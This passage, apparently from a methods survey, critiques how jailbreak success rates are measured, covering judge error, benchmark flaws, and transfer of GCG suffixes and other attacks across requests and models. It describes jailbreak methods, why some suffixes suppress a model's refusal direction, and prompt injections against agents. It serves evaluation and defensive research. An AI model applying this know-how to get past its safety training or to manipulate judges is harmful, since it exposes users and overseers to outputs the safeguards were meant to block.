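For model B, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. A reader would conclude that model B is 14 points less safe, although the true rates are equal. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen when researchers compare attacks, because an attack that leads to rambling or invented answers may get more false positives than one that leads to plain refusals.

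Chouldechova and colleagues point to signs in published work that the judge affects measured success rates. One attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order. HarmBench reports that success rates fell when target models wrote longer responses. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer would rarely make it harmless, so the judge's error rate probably changes with response length.

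If researchers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both of which equal 0.5. However, dividing by 0.60 also widens the margin of error. A margin of 14 points for 50 requests becomes about 23, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. Those rates have to come from the same attack and target model.

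False positives matter most when an attack rarely works. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 2%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The expected reported success rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false positives.

False positives also build up when any of several responses can count as a success, as in the earlier example of a judge with a 1% false positive rate and 50 attempts. At a 5% rate, ten harmless responses give about a 40% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), if the mistakes are independent. False negatives don't build up like this, because a judge that misses one successful response may still accept another. False positives therefore tend to distort a best-of-K rate more than false negatives do.

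In practice, a judge's mistakes on similar responses are often related, which would make the figure lower than 40%. But some attacks select for mistakes. PAIR revises its prompts to raise a judge's score, so it may find a response that fools the judge instead of one that answers the request. Using a different judge for the final evaluation reduces this risk.

### Judges tested against human labels

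The error rates in these examples are made up, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report measured ones in *JailMeter*. They applied 11 attacks to 60 requests, sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded responses with obvious refusal phrases. They then labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand, counting a response as a success only if it reflected an understanding of the original request and answered it completely. Of these, 73 (22%) met that standard.

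The paper reports each judge's accuracy, recall (the TPR) and precision (the share of accepted responses that are real successes). We can use these to calculate each judge's FPR and the success rate it would have produced.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar's | 99% | 91% | 92% |
| HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier | 85% | 21% | 35% |
| HarmBench's instructions for a general model | 81% | 21% | 34% |
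| StrongREJECT | 26% | 3% | 8% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 2% | 22% |

The reported success rate ranged from 0% to 92% on almost the same responses, depending on the judge. The StrongREJECT figures don't fit all 330 responses, so a few of its verdicts may be missing. The judge based on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, classified no response as a success and was still 78% accurate, because most of the responses were failures. HarmBench's two judges were far more useful but only about 80% accurate.

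JailMeter did best with a method that first extracts the parts of a response relevant to the original request and then judges only those parts. The extraction is meant to remove the story, code or role-play that an attack adds. It should also help when an attack rewords a request so much that the model gives a full answer to a milder question. However, the same team designed the method, chose the definition of success and labelled the responses, so the method's lead may be smaller on other data.

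The test was deliberately hard, since it left out the obvious refusals that most judges handle well. Huang and colleagues also ran several of the judges with GPT-4o mini, which wasn't always the model their developers had used. JailbreakRadar's judge, for example, originally ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and the switch may partly explain its false positive rate of 91%.

StrongREJECT's low TPR is harder to reconcile with its good results in Souly and colleagues' test. The two teams used different responses and definitions, and Huang and colleagues required a yes-or-no verdict, while Souly and colleagues compared scores. We can't infer from either result how the Qwen3-30B version behaves. With one response per request, a judge with a TPR of 26% and an FPR of 3% should never give an attack success rate much above 26%, but the Qwen3 version gave 64% for AutoDAN on Vicuna. Evidently, using a different model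 with the same instructions can change the judge a great deal, so the new version needs to be checked against human labels.

### Repeated verdicts on the same response

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response, because its output is partly random at any temperature above 0. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge counts each borderline response as a success half the time, the success rate can be anywhere from 70% to 100% with no change to the attack or the responses.

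To measure this effect, they ran Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo (which leads up to a request over several turns) against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two sizes of Llama Guard 3 judged the responses. The drop of 12 to 24 points mentioned earlier came from requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how judge temperature affects success rates. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate based on a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to its results, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, is for Crescendo when all ten verdicts must be harmful.

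The results section is more plausible. At a temperature of 0, a judge always picks the more likely verdict, so a response judged harmful 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 passes every time. At a temperature of 1, the same response has only a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row, as calculated earlier. A rate based on ten verdicts should therefore fall as the temperature rises.

Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 could raise or lower a success rate based on a single verdict per response. A response with a 30% chance of being judged harmful at a temperature of 1 would never count as a success at 0, but sometimes would at 1. Responses with a chance above 50% would shift the rate the other way. The balance between the two groups depends on the attack and the judge.

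The paper also gives conflicting figures for the size of the test. The results section refers to ten requests, while the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests with five runs each. The requests are a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100, so 1,000 can't be right. Ten requests with five runs each make 50 results, and the margin of error at a rate of 50% is about 14 percentage points, not the 1.4 that 5,000 results would give. Even 14 is too low, because repeating the same ten requests gives little information about other requests.

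Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes a result easier to reproduce but not more accurate. A judge that misclassifies a translated request as an answer will do so every time. Requiring several verdicts of "harmful" removes random mistakes but not those the judge makes consistently.

### Requests that are not harmful

A model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, so answering one isn't a safety failure. A test made up of such requests can't measure whether an attack succeeded, even with a perfect judge of whether the model complied.

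*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the comparison of 17 attacks described earlier, used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories. It based the categories on the usage policies of five companies, and two people checked that each request belonged in its category. It also sent every request, without an attack, to nine models. These unmodified requests counted as successes 3% of the time in the category on illegal activities and 94% of the time in the category on disclosing the use of AI.

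In six of the 16 categories, asking directly worked better than the average attack. Averaging the published rates within each group of categories shows how much this affects the overall result.

| Categories | Unmodified requests | Average attack |
|---|---|---|
| Six where asking worked better | 85% | 67% |
| The other ten | 15% | 46% |
| All 16 | 41% | 54% |

Across all sixteen categories, the attacks seem to raise the success rate by only 13 points. They raised it by 31 points in the ten categories where models usually refused, but lowered it in the other six, perhaps because some models refuse when they recognise the text of a known attack, as Chu and colleagues suggest for the Llama 3 models.

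Chu and colleagues think developers paid the six categories less attention in training, or chose to put usefulness first, because these categories seem less harmful. They still treat the answers as violations of the companies' policies. They find it notable that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often with political requests, since OpenAI explicitly prohibited political campaigning.

Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of the ten political requests a clear violation of the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They judged seven borderline and two harmless. Many were questions about whether the model could do something, not instructions to do it, and a truthful "yes" to such a question isn't campaign material. One request didn't mention politics, and Llama 3 responded as if it were about marketing.

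This audit supports the simpler explanation that the success rate was high because the models had little to refuse. It doesn't establish how many of the 160 requests are invalid, because Chouldechova and colleagues classified only the political requests individually. They give some examples of harmless requests from the adult content category.

They also warn against using such results to compare categories. Nobody has matched the requests for difficulty, so a higher success rate for political content than for fraud may only mean that the political requests were milder.

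Other test sets have related faults. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. A model that handles one of these badly will probably handle the others badly too, so they provide less information than 24 different requests. In another set, models are asked about using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered. In a third, models are asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which they are unlikely to have. They can only refuse or make something up, and a lenient judge would count an invented answer as a success.

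For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues removed near-duplicates and discarded any existing request that at least one of nine well-known models was willing to answer. They also required that someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes responses easier to check and keeps truly dangerous information out of the test. These filters make a success more meaningful, but a high score shows only that an attack can get a model to give harmful information that is already easy to find, not whether it would work on requests for rarer or more technical knowledge.

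## Whether an attack works on other requests

A benchmark contains a few hundred requests at most, but people can ask for harmful things in many other ways. An attack's success rate matters beyond the benchmark only if the attack also works on untested requests. Researchers have studied this most closely for adversarial suffixes, because anyone can add the same string to any request.

### What "universal" means

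Zou and colleagues looked for a single suffix that would make a model comply with any request, and they called such a suffix universal. No experiment can test every request, so in practice researchers call a suffix universal if they fitted it to several requests at once or if it works on many requests. Neither use sets a minimum success rate. A template can be universal in the same loose sense, since its slot accepts any request but the model may still refuse most of them.

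To test universality, researchers split their requests into a training set, which the search uses, and a held-out set, which they don't use until the search is over. Suppose a team trains on five of its ten requests and holds out the other five. The search finds two promising suffixes.

| Suffix | Successes on 5 training requests | Successes on 5 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |

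The search keeps A because it uses only the training requests. The team can then report a 100% success rate, even though B would have been far more useful on new requests.

A search that tries many suffixes will often find one like A by luck. If 1,000 suffixes each have an independent 20% chance of working on any request, a given suffix has only a 0.7% chance of succeeding on at least four of the five training requests, but at least one of the 1,000 almost certainly will. The team would then report a success rate of 80% or more for a suffix that works on 20% of new requests. Results on held-out requests are inflated in the same way if the team tries many suffixes on them and reports the best.

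In the original GCG study, attacks worked almost as well on held-out requests as on the requests used to train them. The universal suffix for Vicuna-7B succeeded on 100% of the 25 training requests and 98% of the 100 held-out ones, and the two rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat were almost as close. AutoPrompt, an older search method, did much worse on Llama-2, but its rates were also nearly equal, at 36% and 35%.

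However, all these requests came from AdvBench, which includes 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. A random draw of 25 training requests would usually include at least one of them, and a random draw of 100 held-out requests would include about five. Some of the held-out requests may therefore have been very similar to training requests.

A separate request set is a stricter test. *SALSA* (2026) describes a suffix-generating model that was trained with AdvBench and tested on MaliciousInstruct. MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests in ten categories, from tax evasion to cyberbullying. These requests cover new topics, but they are all how-to questions and requests for strategies, so testing on them can't show whether a suffix works on a long document or a conversation.

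### Suffixes made for a single request

A suffix can work on many requests even if the search for it used only one. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected over 1,000 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each suffix was made for a single AdvBench request, and they tested all of them on 741 requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

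They also ran a separate search for each of ten requests, three times with different seeds. The resulting suffixes worked on an average of 11% of the 741 requests on Gemma2-2B, 2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, about a third of these suffixes beat a suffix fitted to all ten requests at once, but none did on Gemma2-2B. Each model had only three shared suffixes, so an unlucky search for a shared suffix could explain some of these wins. The shared suffix may also have been easy to beat on Llama-3.1-8B.

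### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked why some suffixes transfer to new requests and others don't. They ran GCG on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 random seeds for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. Pairing each suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for gives 990,000 pairs per model. Llama-3-70B judged the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

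Running the search with 100 seeds helps to show whether an attack succeeded because the request is vulnerable or because the search was lucky. A request is easy to attack if 90 of the seeds find a working suffix, but if only one does, the success was mostly luck.

Transfer was common on Qwen and rare on Llama 3.2. On every model, many different suffixes worked on some requests and almost none worked on others, and a few suffixes worked on far more requests than the rest. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. One likely reason is that their own request was unusually hard. A team that saves only the suffixes that succeed on their own requests would discard these. Ball and colleagues show such suffixes in a grid with one randomly chosen suffix per request, but they don't count them.

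### Measuring a push away from refusal

To explain these differences, the study examines the models' activations, which are the long lists of numbers that represent each token of a prompt at each layer. We can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one direction in this space is closely tied to refusal. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless prompts, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

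The refusal direction is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless prompts:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Let a_i be the activation for request i alone, and a_ij the activation for the same request with suffix j. Each activation is taken at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the direction has the most effect on the model's behaviour. The study then defines three measures.

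Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix:

$$s_i=\langle a_i,v\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. Suffix push is how far the suffix reduces that value:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\langle a_i,v\rangle-\langle a_{ij},v\rangle$$

Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation sideways, at right angles to the refusal direction:

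$$\delta_{ij}=\left\|\left(a_{ij}-p(a_{ij})\right)-\left(a_i-p(a_i)\right)\right\|,\qquad p(a)=\frac{\langle a,v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Here p(a) is the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction, so subtracting it leaves only the sideways part.

In two dimensions, let the refusal direction be (1, 0). A request has the activation (5, 1), and adding a suffix moves it to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

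### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would work on a request it was not made for. The regression accounts for some requests being easier to attack than others and some suffixes being stronger. For each of three measures, the table gives the change in the log-odds of success when the measure rises by one standard deviation, first with that measure alone in the regression and then with all three together.

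| Measure | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Refusal connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

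Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. For an average request and suffix on Qwen, the combined regression gives a 3% chance of success, which rises to 39% if the push is one standard deviation larger. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.41%. Orthogonal shift matters less, and its effect changes sign between models once the regression includes the other measures.

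The evidence for refusal connectivity is weaker than the combined regression suggests. Alone, it has a statistically significant effect only on Vicuna. It becomes significant on Qwen and Llama 2 when the regression also includes suffix push, and the way the study defines the measures may explain why. Rearranging the formula for push gives

$$\langle a_{ij},v\rangle=s_i-\Delta_{ij}$$

which is where the activation ends up along the refusal direction. If only this end point mattered, connectivity would have a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as they do here.

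Vicuna also answers some of the 100 requests without any suffix. The regressions must have included those requests to reach 990,000 pairs, so some apparent transfers were probably answers that Vicuna would have given anyway. The 990,000 pairs also contain only 100 different values of refusal connectivity, one for each request.

The similarity in meaning between two requests predicted very little about whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Ball and colleagues measured similarity with a separate language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and it accounted for at most 0.6% of the variation in success on any of the four models. Similarity measured from each target model's own activations accounted for up to 4.8%. By comparison, the regression with the three refusal measures accounted for 69% on Qwen and 19% on Llama 3.2.

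JailbreakBench may understate the effect of similarity, because it includes only ten requests per category and was designed to avoid duplicates. The result is evidence about transfer between distinct requests, but provides little evidence about transfer between two wordings of the same request.

### From correlation to intervention

The regressions don't prove that a push away from refusal causes a suffix to work. A model that is about to comply may have different activations for some other reason, in which case the push would accompany success without causing it. Ball and colleagues tried two interventions to find out more.

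In one experiment, Vicuna wrote ten rewordings of each request. Suffixes worked less often on the rewordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly, as expected if refusal connectivity matters. But the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so changes in connectivity accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in success. Rewording also changes more than connectivity. Vicuna's instructions let it turn a request into a hypothetical question, which could itself affect the answer.

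The other intervention, tested on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests, changed GCG's search to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger sideways shift. Favouring a larger push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six strengths but lowered it at two. Favouring a larger sideways shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% at the best strength but lowered it at three of the six.

These gains are in the expected direction, but 20 requests are too few to show that the gains would hold for others. The researchers also picked the best strength using the same results they reported. The number of pairs (40,000 for push, from 20 requests and 2,000 suffixes) implies that they tested each suffix on its own request as well as the other 19, so some or all of the improvement could have come from the suffixes' own requests, which isn't transfer.

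Ben-Tov and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a cause, although they studied a different internal measure. They found that GCG suffixes dominate what the model represents at the last few formatting tokens before its reply. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens, nearly all of the previously successful attacks they tested failed. Searching for suffixes that dominate more strongly also produced ones that worked on more of the 741 requests. The average share per suffix rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the difference could be due to chance.

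All of this evidence comes from small models, and the four in the study by Ball and colleagues date from 2023 and 2024. The three measures explained transfer least well on Llama 3.2, where transfer was also rarest, so they may not explain it on newer models that resist suffixes better. Transfer between models was also uneven, with suffixes from Llama 3.2 working better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

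### Rewording the request

Most test sets include only one wording of each harmful goal. A customer who wants our bakery's secret ingredient could ask for it in many ways, and the assistant might refuse one and answer another.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured this without adding any attack. They took 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and made four more versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent all five versions to five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at a temperature of 0.

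No version was the most dangerous on every model. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant change, and only one of these was an increase in harmful answers (GPT-4o-mini with Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%). But the requests that got harmful answers differed between versions. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe response in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other version.

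Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful answers was 14.9% with the original wording and lower with each of the other four. But 27.8% of the requests got a harmful answer in at least one version, so a team that tested only one version would have missed almost half of those requests or more.

This is a best-of-5 rate, so repetition alone might have raised it. Zhou and colleagues checked this by sending the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and found no new harmful answers among the 370 requests. This is good evidence that wording mattered for those two models at a temperature of 0. They didn't run the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap was largest. Five different versions also produce more varied responses than five near-repeats, so the judge has more chances to misjudge one.

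Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. In a separate set of 250, between 6% and 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other version. The models' decisions seem sensitive to wording in general, and rewording doesn't simply weaken their safety training.

An attack's success rate can also depend on how requests are worded. After Zou and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on GPT-3.5, one author had 30 seconds to reword each request that had failed. Nearly all of them then worked. This suggests that the failures had more to do with the wording than with the harmful goals, but the author was looking for wordings that would succeed and could try more than one. They also didn't test the reworded requests without a suffix, so we can't tell how much the suffix still contributed.

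### Rewording the attack

Suffixes found by search tend to depend on their exact words. *FlipJev* (2026) tested short suffixes on models that read a document and return a decision, such as whether an email is safe. One suffix per dataset changed the decision on 114 of 264 documents not used to find it (43%), while a neutral note changed none. When the researchers altered the suffixes to see which parts mattered, no altered version changed more than 4% of the decisions. The combined result is fairly precise, but results for single datasets are not. For example, one suffix changed the decision on 9 of 30 held-out documents, with a 95% interval from 15% to 49%.

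Rewording can weaken ordinary-language jailbreaks as well. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with known jailbreaks. To evade it, the researchers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms until the prompts no longer resembled the known ones. The success rate against the defended model fell from 4.9% to 1.4%, partly because the defence stopped more of the reworded prompts. But the new wording probably weakened the jailbreaks themselves too, since among prompts that got past the first filter, about 71% of the originals succeeded, compared with 42% of the reworded ones.

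Some prompt injections are much less sensitive to wording. *GitInject* (2026) tested two injections against an AI agent that reviews proposed changes to software. All ten paraphrases of each injection worked in a configuration file, and all ten failed in the description of a proposed change. However, the test covered only two attacks on one model, with a single run per paraphrase. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of wording.

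*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested an injection against AI shopping agents with a wider range of wordings, using 90 scenarios built from 16 framings of the same sentence. The injection worked in 73% of them on a Flash-Lite model and 30% on Claude 3 Haiku. A result from one framing would have been a poor guide to the others, especially on Claude. In a related test in ten languages, the success rate was 81% in English, 100% in German and 44% in Russian. The published rates are consistent with about 36 trials per language, which would be enough to distinguish Russian from English but not to rank languages with similar rates.

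### Differences between kinds of harm

Success rates also differ between categories of harm, as Wang and colleagues found with misinformation, but many test sets are too small for such comparisons. JailbreakBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakRadar each have only ten requests per category.

If an attack has a 50% chance of success on every request in ten categories of ten requests each, chance alone will put the best and worst categories about 50 points apart on average, for example at 80% and 30%. A reader could easily mistake this gap for evidence that the model's safeguards work against fraud but not malware. Running the attack again on the same requests wouldn't prevent this mistake, because a category might simply contain a few easy requests, like those that many suffixes worked on in the study by Ball and colleagues.

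Testing more requests per category would reduce the margin of error, but it wouldn't remove the differences in difficulty that Chouldechova and colleagues warned about. Zhou and colleagues used 70 to 100 requests in each of four categories, which gives each category a margin of error of about 10 to 12 percentage points at a success rate of 50%.

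## Whether an attack works on other models

GCG needs access to a model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret for their main models. An attacker can instead run the search on an open model and send the resulting suffix to a commercial one. Two early studies of whether this works reached opposite headline conclusions.

### From open models to commercial ones

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, each fitted to the same 25 requests. They made two of them using Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third using those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They also joined the three into one long suffix. The table gives success rates for 388 other requests on five commercial models of the time.

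| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Long suffix | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row is a best-of-4 rate. Trying all four suffixes raised the rate on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 46.9%. Repeated sampling can't explain this gain, because GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 0.

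The PaLM 2 figures are harder to interpret because the model ran at a temperature of 0.9 and the researchers checked eight responses to each input. The 66% figure is therefore based on up to 32 responses per request. The 36.1% figure for one suffix is compatible with a success rate for a single response of anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

The paper also gives several figures for the same result. Its results table has 46.9% for GPT-4, its overview has 53.6%, and its introduction has "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together. A later paper that quotes a transfer rate to GPT-4 could be using any of these, or the 29.1% for a single suffix.

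A longer search didn't always help. In the run on all four source models, the average success rate on commercial models rose during the first half of the 500 steps, then fell as the suffix began to fit peculiarities of the source models. The loss on the source models did not get worse during this decline. A second team that searches more thoroughly could therefore do better on the source models but worse on other models.

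### A less optimistic replication

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on three of the original sets of source models, making three suffixes for each set, and tested the suffixes on open models. They used 13 open models across the whole study. "Universal" in their title means working on every model, not on every request.

Their measure was the increase in success rate from adding the suffix:

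$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\left(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

This keeps a suffix from looking effective just because the model would have answered the harmful request without it. The test was easier to pass in another way, because it used the same 25 requests as the search and so didn't measure whether a suffix also worked on new requests.

Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the mean increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The developers of these last three models had all used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse responses. Meade and colleagues contrast this with plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good responses, including refusals.

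Preference-trained models were also poor sources of attack suffixes. Three suffixes fitted to Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 either, although Meta developed both.

To study fine-tuning, the team trained a base Llama 2 model on responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of direct requests across five test sets, almost as few as the original. Yet suffixes worked sooner and more often on fine-tuned models as a group than on preference-trained ones, so training a model to refuse plain requests evidently doesn't make it resistant to attack.

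The training method can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI used preference optimisation for GPT-3.5, and Meade and colleagues confirmed that suffixes transferred to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but OpenAI might have patched that model after the first study.

Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer to other models. In tests by Meade and colleagues, GCG didn't find such suffixes in most runs, and the suffixes it found didn't transfer to most other models. Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones and that transferable suffixes may exist for preference-trained models.

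The paper was later given a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Its claim that suffixes are "not universal" became a claim that they don't transfer consistently, which is what the experiments had shown. The conclusion about training methods did not change.

Both studies are now history. Their target models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the rates say little about current ones.

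### Thirty attacks on ten models

In a broader and more recent comparison, Fang and colleagues ran the 30 jailbreaks they had rebuilt on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. The differences between models therefore don't come from different request sets or judges, although the judge's error rates could vary between models.

| Target model | Mean of 30 attacks | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
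|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

Two attacks often worked on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, even though the mean success rate across all 30 attacks was low. Mousetrap, which hides a request behind a series of decoding steps, succeeded 82% of the time, and RTS-Attack, which presents the request as part of a report, succeeded 51% of the time. These two account for nearly half of the mean, and the other 28 attacks average 5%. Half of the 30 attacks never worked, and only five succeeded at least 20% of the time.

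The mean is the success rate for someone who picks one of the 30 attacks at random. Someone who wants a harmful answer will look for an attack that works, so the highest rate is more relevant. GPT-OSS-120B is three times as resistant as GPT-5.1 by the mean, but their highest rates are only 12 points apart. An attacker who could try all 30 attacks on each request would probably succeed more often than with the best single attack.

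The mean also depends on which attacks are in the set. If Fang and colleagues had replaced ten of the attacks that never worked on GPT-OSS-120B with ten that did as well as Mousetrap, the model's mean would have risen from 9% to 36%. Several of the attacks are pairs of variants from the same paper, so some ideas count twice. The set also leaves out gradient-based attacks, which anyone can run on a model with open weights.

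### Rankings that change with the target

The most successful of the 30 attacks on one model can fail completely on another. JAIL-CON-CIT, which disguises the request, had the highest success rate on GPT-5.1, at 94%, and reached 100% on Qwen3-14B, but it never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. TAP, which succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o in the matched-settings test, had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.1.

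The ranking of attack families also seems to change between models. Six of the 30 attacks revise their prompts using the target's responses, as PAIR and TAP do. Five others generate several versions of a prompt and keep the best.

| Target model | Mean of the six that use responses | Mean of the five that sample versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that some models are more vulnerable to many varied attempts than to gradual refinement. Their figures for GPT-5.1 suggest a simpler explanation. Two of the five sampling attacks are variants of JAIL-CON, with rates of 94% and 90%. The other three must average about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use responses. The reversal on GPT-5.1 therefore comes from one paper's attack and is weak evidence about sampling in general.

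Attacks that wrap a request in code or another formal structure had an average success rate of 65% on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. The same caution applies here, because only three of the 30 attacks are of this kind.

Attack papers usually report results on a few models, and the choice of models can decide which attack looks best. In the matched-settings tests, the target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o for 28 of the 30 attacks, partly because Fang and colleagues chose recent GPT models where they could. Researchers who test an attack on GPT-4o while developing it will tend to keep the features that work on that model, which may have contributed to GPT-4o's high mean of 74.5%.

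An attack can have high success rates across this grid without using the same input on every model. PAIR writes new prompts for each target, so its results show whether the method works on other models. A GCG suffix has to work on the new model unchanged, which is a harder test.

### Three explanations of transfer

Zou and colleagues suggest that suffixes fitted to Vicuna work on GPT-3.5 because the two models share training data. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well from an imitation to its original. This would also explain why the suffixes worked so much better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. But Claude's chat interface seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model, which could account for part of the gap.

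A second explanation is that some targets are vulnerable to almost any attack. Every attack in the grid succeeded at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whichever model it was developed on. Zou and colleagues found that Pythia-12B, an open model, complied nearly every time when the request told it to begin by agreeing. A suffix may work on such a model regardless of how similar the source and target are.

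The third explanation is that models represent text internally in similar ways, and attacks exploit these similarities. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested this with 20 open models and 33 attacks. Transfer was more likely when the source and target models represented harmless prompts similarly, and when the attack worked strongly on the source. Attacks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those that used ciphers, perhaps because models process ordinary language in similar ways but differ in how they handle ciphers.

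The study measured transfer by first selecting the prompts that worked well on the source. If A_τ is the set of prompts with a strength of at least τ on the source, and δ(p) is the success of prompt p on the target, the transfer rate is

$$T_\tau=\frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{p\in A_\tau}\delta(p)$$

If 40 prompts are strong on the source model and ten of them also work on the target, the transfer rate is 25%. Only strong prompts are counted because a prompt that fails on the source model is unlikely to work on another.

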